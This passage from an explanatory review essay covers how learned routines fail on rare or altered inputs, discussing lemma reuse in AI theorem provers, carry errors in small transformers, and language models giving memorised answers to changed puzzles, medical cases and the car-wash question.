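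Even a well-trained model can only give a judgment about whether a lemma's hypotheses hold. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of language models in formal mathematics, argues that such judgments are weaker evidence than a proof assistant's check. The model also needs to know what the hypotheses are, and a research paper may state them pages before the lemma. *LemmaBench* (2026) extracts lemmas from papers together with their assumptions. When GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged whether the extracted lemmas were self-contained, they applied substantially different criteria.

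### Whether AI systems learn lemmas that transfer

A proof assistant can guarantee that a stored lemma is true, but the lemma saves work only if later proofs need it. Human mathematicians are selective about which lemmas they name for reuse. In *Learning-assisted Theorem Proving with Millions of Lemmas*, Kaliszyk and Urban (2014) analysed Flyspeck, a formal library with 23,323 named theorems and about 1.7 billion elementary inference steps, each of which proves a statement. Only a tiny fraction of these statements had names that later proofs could cite. Flyspeck's contributors left some strong lemmas unnamed and proved them over and over. Adding the most useful unnamed lemmas to the library made automated provers significantly stronger.

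LEGO-Prover (2024) uses a language model to write lemmas in Isabelle and store them for later problems. It learned over 20,000 lemmas, and its reported results were better than those of earlier systems. Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024), in *Library Learning Doesn't*, examined its logs for solved problems. Only 1,233 of the lemmas had been in the model's prompt on a successful attempt. Exactly one appeared word for word in two solutions, and none appeared in three. They then gave each problem its own library, so that nothing could pass from one problem to another. On a small sample of 12 problems, this version solved only one fewer than the original.

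A lemma could still have helped as a model for writing a similar one. Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2025), in *LLM Library Learning Fails*, tested this with newer language models by measuring how much of each lemma's text appeared in the proofs. The system used stored lemmas, sometimes word for word, but typically in only one problem. Across two or more problems, text from retrieved lemmas appeared no more than text from lemmas the system had never retrieved. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues conclude that most of the lemmas were too specific.

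They attribute LEGO-Prover's advantage to its larger computing budget. Each attempt cost about 6 times as much as one by a simpler system without a library, and 14 times as much with the model o3-mini. LEGO-Prover usually solved more problems when both systems had the same number of attempts, but the simpler system matched or beat it when they had the same budget.

*DreamProver* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports much more reuse with far fewer lemmas. The system alternates between two stages. In the first, it tries to prove training problems and collects the intermediate results. In the second, it groups similar results, uses a language model to propose a more general lemma for each group, and keeps only the lemmas it can prove in Lean. When the library is full, it deletes the least-used lemmas. The libraries for inequalities, number theory and combinatorics held 41, 75 and 39 lemmas.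 On new problems, the system used 58% of these lemmas on average, and they contributed to 71% of the theorems it proved.

The selection of lemmas made a large difference in a comparison on 154 inequality problems. DreamProver solved 104 with its full method and 55 without a library. When it generated lemmas in a single pass and retrieved them much as LEGO-Prover does, it solved 61. A version that did not refine its lemmas over several rounds or group similar results built an oversized library and solved 53, slightly fewer than with no library.

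ProofEvolve has the strongest evidence for reuse in a setting designed to reward it. Ye and colleagues constructed families of problems in which each later theorem builds on lemmas from earlier ones. The system solved 19.8% of the theorems when its library could grow and 7.3% when they emptied the library before each theorem. This shows that reusing lemmas works when the right ones exist, but not how often they exist in ordinary mathematics.

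On 744 competition-style theorems from outside the library, the gain was smaller. ProofEvolve's language model proved 49.5% of them in one attempt without help, and 53.4% when its prompt included eight relevant proofs from a library of 5,546. Eight random proofs from the same library gave 49.6%, so the benefit came from relevance rather than a longer prompt. However, the model used these proofs as examples, rather than Lean applying them as lemmas. Of the 351 additional successes across three runs, 322 copied none of the proofs word for word.

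The negative and positive findings are compatible. LEGO-Prover kept thousands of narrow lemmas and was tested on varied competition problems. DreamProver learned a few general lemmas from training problems in the same field as the test problems, and ProofEvolve's largest relative gain came on problems built to share lemmas. The results do differ on whether old proofs help as examples. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues found no sign that they helped in LEGO-Prover, while Ye and colleagues found a gain of about four percentage points with a newer model and a library of complete proofs.

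The work of building a library complicates the comparison with provers that don't keep one. DreamProver generated 48% fewer tokens (the units of text that a language model produces) than Hilbert, a strong prover without a persistent library, but that figure covers only the test problems, not the five rounds of learning beforehand. ProofEvolve's library of 5,546 proofs likewise came from attempts on nearly 10,000 other theorems. This work can be worthwhile if enough later problems use the same lemmas, but most of LEGO-Prover's effort went into lemmas that it used once or never.

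## Why errors gather on rare inputs

A lemma that nobody uses wastes effort, but it doesn't give wrong answers. A learned routine sometimes does, and its errors tend to gather on kinds of input that the learner seldom met. A short argument explains why:

1. A learner has limited capacity, so it cannot store an accurate response to every kind of input.
2. Learning reduces the average error over the inputs that the learner meets.
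3. The learner therefore ends up least accurate on rare inputs, because errors there add least to the average.

Suppose a shopping agent predicts the discount on an order before it reaches the checkout. In 99 orders out of 100 the discount is $0, and in the remaining one it is $5. If the agent can store only one prediction, q, and learns by reducing the average squared error, it has to minimise

0.99 × q² + 0.01 × (5 − q)².

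The best choice is q = $0.05, which makes the prediction 5 cents too high on an ordinary order and $4.95 too low on a discounted one. The error is 99 times larger on discounted orders, which are 99 times rarer than ordinary ones.

If the agent could recognise discounted orders, it could store separate predictions of $0 and $5 and make no errors, however rare the discounts were. Rarity causes errors here only because both kinds of order share one prediction. Training on equal numbers of both kinds would not help much, because the best shared prediction would then be $2.50, which is wrong by $2.50 every time.

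Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues (2020), in *A theory of learning to infer*, apply this reasoning to the way people judge probabilities. The fullest account is in a doctoral thesis by Dasgupta (2019), *Algorithmic approaches to ecological rationality in humans and machines*. Given some data d, the exact answer to a question is P(h|d), the probability that hypothesis h is true. Working this out afresh each time is general reasoning, and it can be very slow. The learner instead has a network with adjustable settings φ, which gives a quick approximation Q_φ(h|d). Learning looks for the settings

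φ* = argmin E[ D( Q_φ(h|d) ‖ P(h|d) ) ].

D measures how far the quick answer is from the exact one, and E averages this over questions, weighting each by how often it comes up. "Argmin" means the settings that make this average smallest. Every question shares the same settings φ, just as both kinds of order shared q. Dasgupta points out that a learner with unlimited capacity would not need to share settings between questions, so the trade-off would disappear.

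### What happens when capacity changes

Psychologists have long studied probability judgments with two urns, one containing mostly red balls and the other mostly blue. The experimenter picks an urn, draws some balls from it and asks how likely it is that they came from the red urn. The exact answer combines how likely each urn was to begin with (the prior) with how strongly the balls favour one urn over the other (the likelihood). In terms of odds,

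log(final odds) = a × log(prior odds) + b × log(likelihood ratio),

where a and b both equal 1 in an exact calculation. People usually behave as if both weights were below 1. They underreact to the balls most when the sample is large or when the urns are very different, in which case the evidence should be most convincing.

Dasgupta trained a small network on the questions from 15 of these experiments. With two hidden units (the units between a network's input and its output), the network underreacted in the same ways as people. With eight, its answers to the same questions were almost exact, so the difference came from capacity.

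The network's worst errors were on extreme probabilities, which need not be rare, so this result alone doesn't show that errors gather on rare inputs. In a second, more direct simulation, Dasgupta kept two hidden units but made strong evidence rare in training, with the balls hardly favouring either urn in 90% of the questions. On the original test questions, the network was still accurate when the odds were close to even. But it had almost stopped responding to strong evidence, giving log-odds between about −1 and +1 (probabilities between 27% and 73%) for everything else.

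Researchers can also reduce a person's effective capacity. *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression* reports three tasks in which people simplified their choices by ignoring some details of the situation. They favored the actions they had chosen most often before, especially under time pressure or when they had something else to remember. They showed the same bias when several actions were equally good, where it can be a sensible way to save effort because choosing the usual action loses no reward. The bias causes errors when a rare situation calls for a different action.

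Engineers run a similar experiment whenever they shrink a trained neural network so that it needs less memory or computation. They may delete some of its weights (pruning), store each weight less precisely (quantisation) or train a smaller network to copy its outputs (distillation). *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* (Hooker, Courville and colleagues, 2019) found that pruned image classifiers could keep nearly the same overall accuracy while doing disproportionately worse on a small set of images. Many of these images were of kinds underrepresented in the training data, but many were also noisy or hard for people to classify, so rarity was not the only cause. Distillation carries a similar risk in principle, since a small network that agrees with the original on 99% of inputs may be wrong on all of the remaining 1%.

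### What happens when the mix of inputs changes

A learner that adapts to the questions it meets should make different errors if it meets different questions. Dasgupta and colleagues tested this on 201 people. On each trial, a wheel of fortune picked one of two urns, and a ball was drawn from it. Participants could see the wheel and the contents of both urns, and judged which urn the ball came from.

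For the first eighty trials, one group had wheels that strongly favoured one urn (by 70% to 90%) and urns with similar contents. The other group had wheels close to even and urns with very different contents. Both groups then answered the same kinds of test questions. The table shows the weights that each group and a small network trained on the same trials gave to the two clues. An exact calculation would give each clue a weight of 1.

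| More useful clue in practice | People: wheel | People: ball | Network: wheel | Network: ball |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.21 |
| Ball | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.29 | 0.71 |

Both people and the network gave more weight to the clue that had been useful in practice. The effect was much smaller in people, perhaps because eighty trials had little influence compared with a lifetime of judging evidence, or because people partly reasoned through each question. The experiment supports the idea that people's shortcuts adapt to past questions. It supports the claim about rare questions only indirectly, because it varied how informative each clue was rather than how often each kind of question appeared.

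In a study by Cohen and colleagues, which Dasgupta discusses, people solved probability problems about real situations such as medical diagnosis. Their answers followed the exact ones closely when the stated probabilities were realistic, and much less closely when they were not. The exact calculation is the same in both cases, so a learned routine for familiar probabilities could explain the difference. But people may also not have believed the unrealistic numbers.

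The limiting case of a rare input is one that never occurs in training. Psychologists often use this problem: 85% of a city's taxis are Blue and 15% are Green, and a witness who is right 80% of the time says that the taxi in an accident was Green. The probability that it really was Green is

(0.15 × 0.8) / (0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2) ≈ 41%.

Many people give a much higher figure because they ignore how common each kind of taxi is. In several of the studies that found this, each participant saw only one set of taxi proportions. Participants who saw two sets generally paid more attention to the proportions, although some of those studies also found some neglect. Dasgupta's network behaved similarly. Its answers did not depend on the proportions at all when they never varied in training, and depended on them somewhat when they did. The network that never learned to check crackers for allergens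 has the same fault.

### The arithmetic of long carries

Probability judgments make the argument hard to test because people bring so much experience to them. Addition is a simpler test because every sum has one right answer and anyone can work out how often each kind of sum occurs.

A column that adds to 10 or more sends a carry to the column on its left. A column that adds to exactly 9 sends a carry only if it receives one. In 44445 + 55555, the units add to 10 and the other four columns each add to 9, so the carry from the units passes through every column and the total is 100,000.

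If all digits are equally likely, 45 of the 100 possible pairs add up to 10 or more, and 10 pairs add up to 9. The chance that the units column creates a carry that runs through all four remaining columns is

0.45 × 0.1⁴ = 0.000045,

or about 1 in 22,000. A routine that misses only this case has an accuracy of 99.9955% on random sums, yet it gets 44445 + 55555 wrong every time.

Routines that can follow a carry through fewer columns fail more often. If a routine is wrong on a fraction p of random sums, its chance of getting through 10,000 random tests without an error is (1 − p)^10,000:

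| Longest run of 9s the routine can handle | Random five-digit sums it gets wrong | Chance of passing 10,000 random tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 column | 1 in 74 | Practically zero |
| 2 columns | 1 in 1,100 | About 0.01% |
| 3 columns | 1 in 22,000 | 64% |

A tester would almost certainly notice the faults in the first two rows, but would miss the fault in the last row nearly two times out of three. Errors therefore also gather on rare inputs because people find and repair the common ones first. This effect doesn't depend on limited capacity.

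More random testing helps with short sums, where about 67,000 tests would give a 95% chance of including the longest carry. But each extra column makes the longest carry ten times rarer. In ten-digit sums, it occurs about once in 2.2 billion, so a million random tests would almost certainly miss it. A tester who knows about carries can find the fault with a single sum chosen to produce the longest one.

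### A network that stops after two columns

Quirke and Barez (2023), in *Understanding Addition In Transformers*, found a fault of this kind in a real network. The network was a transformer, the type behind large language models, but with only one layer. They trained it to add five-digit numbers and write the answer from left to right, so it had to compute whether a carry was coming before it wrote the lower digits.

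By disabling parts of the network and watching which answers changed, they worked out how it produced the middle digits of an answer. For each digit, the network combines three facts:

- what the two digits in that column add up to, ignoring any carry
- whether the next column to the right creates a carry or adds up to 9
- whether the column after that creates a carry

The network computes each digit of a sum from only that digit's column and the two columns to its right. It can therefore add 45 and 55, where the carry passes through one column of digits that sum to 9, but it is unreliable on 445 + 555, where the carry passes through two. Quirke and Barez wrote this method as a short program. The program gives 99,000 instead of 100,000 for 44445 + 55555, because the two leftmost columns are too far from the units to receive the carry.

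They suggest that the network was too small to learn everything accurately and so learned the common cases at the expense of the rare one. This fits both the argument from limited capacity and the order in which they expected the network to learn. They estimated that learning to add single columns would reduce the training error by about 50%, and learning to pass carries along would reduce it by about 5%.

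But rarity cannot be the whole explanation, because Quirke and Barez had already added more long carries to the training data. Quirke, Neo and Barez later tried several remedies in *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (2024). More hard examples made training faster but did not reduce the final error. Adding attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions, did not help a one-layer network either. Two layers with two heads each were still not enough. The smallest design that made a large difference had two layers with three heads each.

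The later study also measured how often a one-layer network failed, and found 12,621 errors in a million five-digit sums. If those sums were random, one can check this against the explanation. A carry that has to pass through at least two columns of 9 can start in any of the three rightmost columns, so the expected rate is

3 × 0.45 × 0.1² = 1.35%,

or 13,500 errors in a million. The two figures are close enough to suggest that long carries account for nearly all of the network's errors. It has an accuracy of almost 99% overall and can still be wrong on almost every sum of this one kind.

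### Making rare cases common in training

The errors depend on what is rare in training, which may not be rare in the world. A designer who knows that long carries are difficult when adding numbers can put as many in the training data as necessary. Quirke and colleagues devoted 60% of their training data to difficult cases. To create long carries, they changed some digits in random sums so that more columns added up to 9.

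They trained 46 networks on addition, subtraction or both, nearly all with at least two layers. Of these, 29 made fewer than 10 errors in a million test questions, an accuracy above 99.999%. The accurate addition networks had learned a method that works for carries of any length. It puts each column into one of three groups:

- **Carry:** the digits add up to 10 or more.
- **No carry:** the digits add up to 8 or less.
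- **Uncertain:** the digits add up to 9.

An uncertain column takes its carry value from the column to its right. In 44445 + 55555, the units column carries, so the four uncertain columns do too, and the answer is correct. The network settles every uncertain column before it writes the first digit.

In subtraction, early networks also got an even rarer case wrong, answering "minus zero" instead of "plus zero" when both numbers were identical. Identical numbers appear in about 0.0001% of random six-digit subtractions. Quirke and colleagues raised that share to 0.6% in the training data.

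This remedy needs a network with enough capacity to use the extra examples. The one-layer network lacked that capacity, and so did the shopping agent with a single stored prediction, which improved on discounted orders but got worse on ordinary ones. The lemma experiment by Xu and colleagues may show a milder version of this trade-off, since training on broken preconditions made the model much better at detecting them but somewhat less accurate on ordinary cases. Most designers would accept that trade-off, but they would need to know about it.

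A network with enough capacity for an accurate method may still not learn one. Only two of the seven networks trained on subtraction alone met the standard of fewer than 10 errors in a million. Two of the seven differed only in their random starting point, yet one made 2 errors in a million and the other made 3,889. The less accurate network therefore had the capacity for an accurate method but did not learn it in training.

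A network that makes no errors on a million questions could still have a true error rate of up to 3.7 per million, at 95% confidence. In ten-digit sums, the longest carry occurs far less often than that, so success on random sums would be almost no evidence that a network can handle it. Sums chosen for their long carries are better evidence, and the networks can solve ones such as 5,555,555,555 + 4,444,444,448. Quirke and colleagues also searched all 27 accurate networks that could add and found the parts that the method requires in every one. They tested four of them in more detail by changing the internal signal for a carry and checking that the right digits of the answer changed.

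The greatest limitation is that someone must know which cases to add. This is easy in arithmetic, because the rules of addition show exactly which cases are hard. A designer of shopping agents might think of discounts and allergens but not of a kind of promotion no shop has offered before. Deliberately searching for failures can reveal more cases, but nobody can be sure of finding them all. Quirke and colleagues also don't claim that their results apply to large language models, which add numbers in less orderly ways.

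### Unlikely answers in language models

Language models learn from such a wide range of text that nobody can list all the rare cases in advance, but it is possible to predict which ones will be difficult. Most of their training consists of predicting the next word in text from the internet, a process called autoregression. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned that models would therefore do better when the correct answer was a likely piece of text, even in tasks where likelihood should make no difference.

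One test asked GPT-4 to decode a shift cipher, in which every letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The decoding steps are the same for every message. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence, but only 13% when it was an unlikely string of words. On reversing a list of words, it scored 97% when the answer was likely and 53% when it was unlikely.

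The frequency of the task also mattered. Shifting each letter 13 places is a well-known way of hiding text online, and appears there more than 100 times as often as a shift of 12. In one example, GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13, but decoded the same sentence from a shift of 12 as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." The wrong answer is fluent English, so a reader who didn't check it against the encoded text would have no reason to doubt it.

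Limited capacity may contribute to such errors, but uncertainty about the input could also produce them. Suppose a model has narrowed a coded word down to two candidates. The letters favour an unusual word by 4 to 1, but the other word is 20 times as common in ordinary text. The combined odds favour the common word by 5 to 1, so choosing it is right five times out of six on ordinary text, and training on such text rewards that choice. But the choice is wrong whenever the message contains the unusual word. A program that shifts each letter exactly avoids this error because it leaves no uncertainty about the word.

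Reasoning step by step should reduce the uncertainty, and OpenAI trained o1 to work through problems in a long chain of thought before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the earlier tests on a preview of o1 released in September 2024. It was often much better than earlier models, but its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. It also tended to use more tokens on unlikely answers in all four tasks where they varied how likely the answer was.

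On the original tests, o1 did about equally well on common and rare versions of the same task. Earlier models had been much worse at some rare versions, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first. McCoy and colleagues suspected that the tests had become too easy to reveal a difference, so they made two of them harder. When o1 had to sort words that all began with the letter i, it did substantially better in alphabetical order than in reverse. When it had to decode shift ciphers, it handled shifts of 12 and 13 equally well if the answer was very likely, but did worse on the rarer shift of 12 if the answer was less likely.

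Rare inputs can require more reasoning even when accuracy barely changes. On acronyms, o1 scored 100% on the common version and 99.9% on the rare one, but it used far more tokens on the rare one. If a user limits how long a model can reason, its accuracy could fall more on rare inputs than on common ones.

These percentages describe models from 2023 and 2024, not current ones. The explanation is likely to stay relevant for longer because it suggests that step-by-step reasoning can inherit the same weakness. McCoy and colleagues propose that because a model writes its chain of thought one token at a time, each step can drift towards familiar text. They add that a model that compares several lines of reasoning may prefer one that leads to a familiar answer because that answer seems more plausible. One remedy they propose is to hand part of the work to a component that doesn't judge probability,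 such as a program that the model writes and runs. Such a program can decode a shift cipher by moving every letter back by the same number of places, however unlikely the message is.

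## Familiar problems with a decisive change

The discounted order in the shop looks like every other order, so the routine's trigger is present even though its applicability condition fails. Other rare inputs often look unusual, such as a string of unlikely words.

Researchers can build such cases by taking a problem that people or models know well and changing one fact that matters. Psychologists have done this since the 1940s, and many tests now do the same with language models.

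### Water jars and chess positions

Abraham Luchins (1942), in *Mechanization in Problem Solving*, asked people to measure out water with three jars. In one problem, the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 quarts, and the target is 100 quarts. The solution is to fill the largest jar, then pour from it into the 21-quart jar once and the 3-quart jar twice:

127 − 21 − 3 − 3 = 100.

The next several problems could be solved the same way. Then Luchins gave people jars of 23, 49 and 3 quarts and a target of 20. The practised method works (49 − 23 − 3 − 3 = 20), but 23 − 3 is much quicker. Most people who had done the practice problems used the long method, while people who hadn't done them nearly always used the short one. When a familiar solution keeps someone from finding a better one, psychologists call it the Einstellung effect, after a German word for a mental set.

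On that problem, the routine only adds some extra pouring. Another of Luchins's problems has jars of 28, 76 and 3 quarts and a target of 25. The practised method gives 76 − 28 − 3 − 3 = 42, but the answer is 28 − 3. Many of the practised people failed to solve it, although people without the practice rarely had trouble. Anyone who does the sum can see that 42 is wrong, but they still have to work out what to pour instead. Luchins also had some people write "Don't be blind" on their papers before the later problems. More of them then found the short method, but many still did not.

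In *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, Heather Sheridan and Eyal Reingold (2013) tracked the eye movements of expert and novice players as they chose a move. Each position contained a familiar move in one part of the board and a better move in another. When the familiar move was good but not the best, players who chose it kept looking at it throughout, while the experts who found the best move gradually looked away from the familiar one. When the familiar move was a blunder, every expert and most novices avoided it, and both groups gradually stopped looking at it.

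A familiar pattern can therefore hold a player's attention without deciding the move. A likely reason is that chess players check a move by imagining the opponent's reply. This reveals blunders but not moves that are merely second best, because nothing bad follows from them. If this is right, experts are protected only from mistakes that the check can reveal, and the protection should be weaker when the consequences come many moves later or when players have too little time to check.

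When a language model gives the standard answer to an altered puzzle, there is no opponent to expose the mistake. The answer was correct for the original puzzle, so it looks reasonable unless the model checks it against the new facts.

### Puzzles that became easier

On an island there are 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two chameleons of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. They can never all end up the same colour, because each meeting changes the difference between any two colour counts by 0 or 3. If all the chameleons matched, the other two colour counts would both be zero, and so would their difference. The starting differences are 2, 2 and 4, and none of these can reach zero in steps of 3.

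*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, 2025) simplified 97 well-known puzzles with small edits. One puzzle asks whether chameleons of three colors can all become the same color, if two of different colors both change to the third when they meet. Increasing the number of purple chameleons from 13 to 15 makes the puzzle trivial, because each purple chameleon can meet a yellow one and they all turn maroon. OpenAI's o1 correctly answered that the chameleons could all match, but it adapted the original puzzle's argument about differences between the color counts and never mentioned pairing them up.

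Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Recitation over Reasoning*, made similar changes to 158 simple text problems in Chinese. In one, two cars start 300 km apart and drive towards each other at 60 and 70 km/h, so they meet after 300/130 hours, or about 2 hours 18 minutes. In the altered version they drive away from each other and never meet. Three models took both tests:

| Model | Malek: original | Malek: simplified | Yan: original | Yan: altered |
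|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 75% | 20% | 73% | 21% |
| o1 | 87% | 60% | 86% | 30% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 88% | 60% | 86% | 23% |

Two newer models did better on the simplified puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 94% to 63%, and o3 from 88% to 74%. The models that Yan and colleagues tested dropped by 52 percentage points on average. The 32 altered problems with no solution were especially hard, and no model got more than 15% of them right. But these problems explain only a little of the drop. Without them, o1 would still score only about 34% on the altered problems.

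Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *Phantom Recall*, made 149 changes to 25 classic puzzles. They describe the leading models as nearly perfect on the originals. On the altered versions, o3 scored 60%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58%, Claude Sonnet 4 54% and GPT-4o 30%. Five smaller open models scored between 22% and 50%.

Some of these failures are open to dispute. In one puzzle, three ants on the corners of a triangle "randomly pick the clockwise direction", and the solver must find the probability of a head-on collision. The intended answer is 0, since all the ants walk the same way. Several models assumed that each ant picks a direction at random and answered 3/4, the solution to the original puzzle. Their assumption is a reasonable reading of a sentence that makes little sense as written. In another puzzle, a dog crosses a river on a rainy day without a bridge and without wetting its fur.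 The official answer is that the dog is bald, but the original solution, a frozen river, is nearly as plausible.

### Whether memory of the original causes the errors

A model could fail an altered puzzle simply because it cannot solve it. Malek and colleagues tested this by rewriting 64 of their simplified puzzles in a new setting, keeping the logic the same and the solution equally easy. The chameleons, for example, became football fans who change teams when they meet. If the original wording triggers a memorised solution, models should do better on the rewritten puzzles.

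All nine models did better on the reworded puzzles. GPT-4o went from 33% to 52% and o1 from 50% to 59%. o3 gained the least, going from 75% to 80%, or about three of the 64 puzzles. It had also scored slightly higher on the simplified versions (75%) than on the originals (73%). The wording therefore hurt most models, but it hurt o3, the newest OpenAI model in the comparison, much less than its predecessors. The rewriting may also have made some puzzles clearer, which would exaggerate the effect.

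The models' written solutions are further evidence of this. Human readers found irrelevant material from the original puzzle in 38 of o1's 97 solutions. In 22 of these, o1 gave almost exactly the solution to the original puzzle and got the answer wrong.

Yan and colleagues found a related pattern in a second set of 57 problems about images, many of them famous optical illusions. GPT-4.5 scored 91% on the original questions and 18% on the altered ones. Amazon's Nova-Pro scored only 60% on the originals, but 52% on the altered ones. OpenAI's models were more likely to name the illusion in their answers. Recognising an illusion helps a model answer the usual question about it, but may also make the model miss a change to the question.

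Models may also be treating the change as a typing error. This would not always be a failure, since a helpful assistant should often correct its user's mistakes. To test this explanation, Yan and colleagues told the models that the problems contained no errors and that they should follow the literal wording. This raised o1's score on altered problems from 30% to 41%, but the average gain across models was only about 5 points. Mistaking the change for a typing error therefore explains some of the failures, but probably not most of them.

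### Noticing the change and overriding it

Models sometimes identify the change and then reject it. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) alters Fibonacci's puzzle about a pair of rabbits that breeds every month by making the rabbits "permanently infertile", so their number never changes. Qwen3-32B produced this reading, rejected it as trivial, concluded that the rabbits must be only temporarily infertile, and calculated the usual Fibonacci numbers.

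Their test has 84 mathematics problems and 80 puzzles. Several of the models let users switch extended reasoning on or off, which makes it possible to compare the same model in both modes. These are the results on the puzzles:

| Model | Registered the condition, reasoning off | Correct, reasoning off | Registered the condition, reasoning on | Correct, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 84% | 68% | 96% | 37% |
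| Qwen3-235B | 86% | 65% | 97% | 38% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 89% | 73% | 80% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 94% | 66% | 94% | 66% |

A language model judged whether the opening of each solution had registered the condition, so those columns are approximate. Qwen3-32B seems to have registered the condition more often with reasoning on, but it gave the right answer little more than half as often as with reasoning off. In Lakatos's terms, it identified the guilty lemma but still used it. The 80 puzzles come from only ten basic ones, so a few hard ones could greatly affect these scores.

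Other comparisons seem to favour reasoning, but they were between different models, so something else could explain the gap. On the altered puzzles of Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, o3 scored twice as high as GPT-4o, and each reasoning model beat its non-reasoning counterpart. When Yan and colleagues switched reasoning on and off in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, its score on altered problems barely changed (25% with reasoning and 27% without). The tests that switched reasoning on and off in the same model suggest that extended reasoning did not reliably stop models of that generation from giving a familiar solution, and that it sometimes led them to defend it.

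Jang and colleagues also limited the reasoning to 2,000 tokens. Qwen3-32B's score on altered competition problems rose from 30% to 51%, but its score on the original problems fell from 73% to 29%, because those problems require long reasoning.

### A diagnosis that should change

Puzzle sets contain tricks by design, and a model might do better on an ordinary case in which one fact matters. *MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested this in medicine with 5,383 pairs of written patient cases covering 49 diseases. Each pair has a control case and a trap case. The trap case keeps most of the patient's story but replaces the findings that distinguish the disease from a similar one, so the correct diagnosis changes. Four physicians reviewed 1,500 pairs and accepted 96% of them.

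The main measure is the bias trap rate, which is how often a model that diagnoses the control case correctly gives the same diagnosis for the paired trap case. The rate was 52% for GPT-5, 61% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 43% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5 completely ignored the decisive symptoms in over 35% of these errors.

A model can lower its trap rate without getting more trap cases right, by making different mistakes. Out of every 100 pairs, GPT-5 got about 54 control cases right. In those 54 pairs, it repeated the diagnosis for the trap case in 28, switched to the correct one in 16, and gave a third diagnosis in 10. Lingshu-7B, a small medical model, had a trap rate of only 37%, but out of every 100 pairs it got just 15 control cases right and got both cases right in 3.

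Chen and colleagues conclude that stronger models have stronger expectations, which make them more likely to overlook contrary evidence. Their figures support this less clearly if one counts correct switches instead, because Gemini 2.5 Pro's result fits the claim but GPT-5's does not. After a correct control diagnosis, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each switched correctly in 29% of pairs, Lingshu-7B in 21% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 20%.

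We can also infer little about medical practice from these percentages. Chen and colleagues selected control cases in which two diagnoses were almost equally probable, so even the best models got barely half of them right. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 were also part of the panel that decided which pairs to keep, and were then tested on those pairs.

### Walking to the car wash

In February 2026 a question spread online about whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. The car has to be at the car wash, but all four chat assistants in the original post recommended walking. *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a follow-up test of 53 models, only five of which answered correctly every time.

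They argue that even the answer "drive" is ambiguous. A model may give it because it has worked out that the car must be there, or because it treats driving as the safe answer to any such question. Removing the constraint distinguishes the two. If someone is going to the car wash only to buy a gift card, a model that understands the constraint should say "walk", while a model that always gives the safe answer will still say "drive".

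Their first experiment tested whether the constraint governs the decision or only shifts it. For seven open models, they measured how strongly each one favoured walking at 14 distances d, from 10 metres to 100 kilometres:

s(d) = log p(walk) − log p(drive).

A positive score means that the model gives "walk" a higher probability than "drive". A score of 4.9 means the probability is about 130 times as high. The questions were about the car wash, where driving is always right, and a coffee shop, where walking makes sense if the shop is nearby.

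If the constraint governs the decision, distance should not matter for the car wash. Its curve should be flat and below zero throughout. Soar's conditions work like this, because a rule whose condition fails does not fire, whatever else favours it. If the constraint is just one influence among several, the car-wash curve should have the same shape as the coffee-shop curve but sit lower:

s_car wash(d) ≈ s_coffee(d) + δ,

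where δ is a negative number, the push that the constraint gives towards driving.

All seven models followed the second pattern. The correlation between the two curves ranged from 0.80 to 0.97, and the average shift from −2.0 to −10.1. Here are four of the models:

| Model | Coffee shop at 10 m | Car wash at 10 m | Shortest tested distance at which it drives to the car wash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | 1 km |
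| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | 2 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | 10 m |

The constraint had the largest effect on Qwen3-4B, but the model's output was still "walk" because its bias toward walking short distances was so strong. Only GPT-OSS-120B answered correctly at every distance. Li and colleagues attribute this to its weak bias toward walking, which even a modest shift could overcome.

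At 10 metres, GPT-OSS-120B correctly recommended walking to the coffee shop and driving to the car wash, but a third scenario shows how narrow the margin was. When someone with a flat tyre needed a new one from a nearby tyre shop, the constraint shifted the model's score by only 0.5 on average, and at 10 metres the model recommended walking.

In this experiment, the models had to answer without first reasoning in writing. The curves therefore show their first inclination, which reasoning might correct. Li and colleagues also tested models that could answer freely.

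In a broader test of 500 everyday questions, fourteen models did worst when an object had to be at the destination, like the car at the car wash. They averaged 61.5% accuracy on these questions, compared with 82% to 93% on questions with other hidden constraints, such as a shop that does not offer the service. The strength of the misleading cue also mattered in this test. On 19 scenarios, accuracy was 70% with a strong cue, 76% with a moderate one and 84% with a weak one.

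### Testing with and without the constraint

The most careful of the three tests is CORE-100, a set of 100 scenarios that each come in two versions. One version removes the constraint and changes as little else as possible. In one scenario, the item is a couch, which is too heavy to carry, and changing "couch" to "lamp" reverses the right choice. Five people judged each version independently, and Li and colleagues kept only the scenarios in which at least four agreed on the action. They finalized the scenarios before showing them to any model.

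They measure selectivity as

S = P(cautious action when the constraint applies) − P(same action when it does not).

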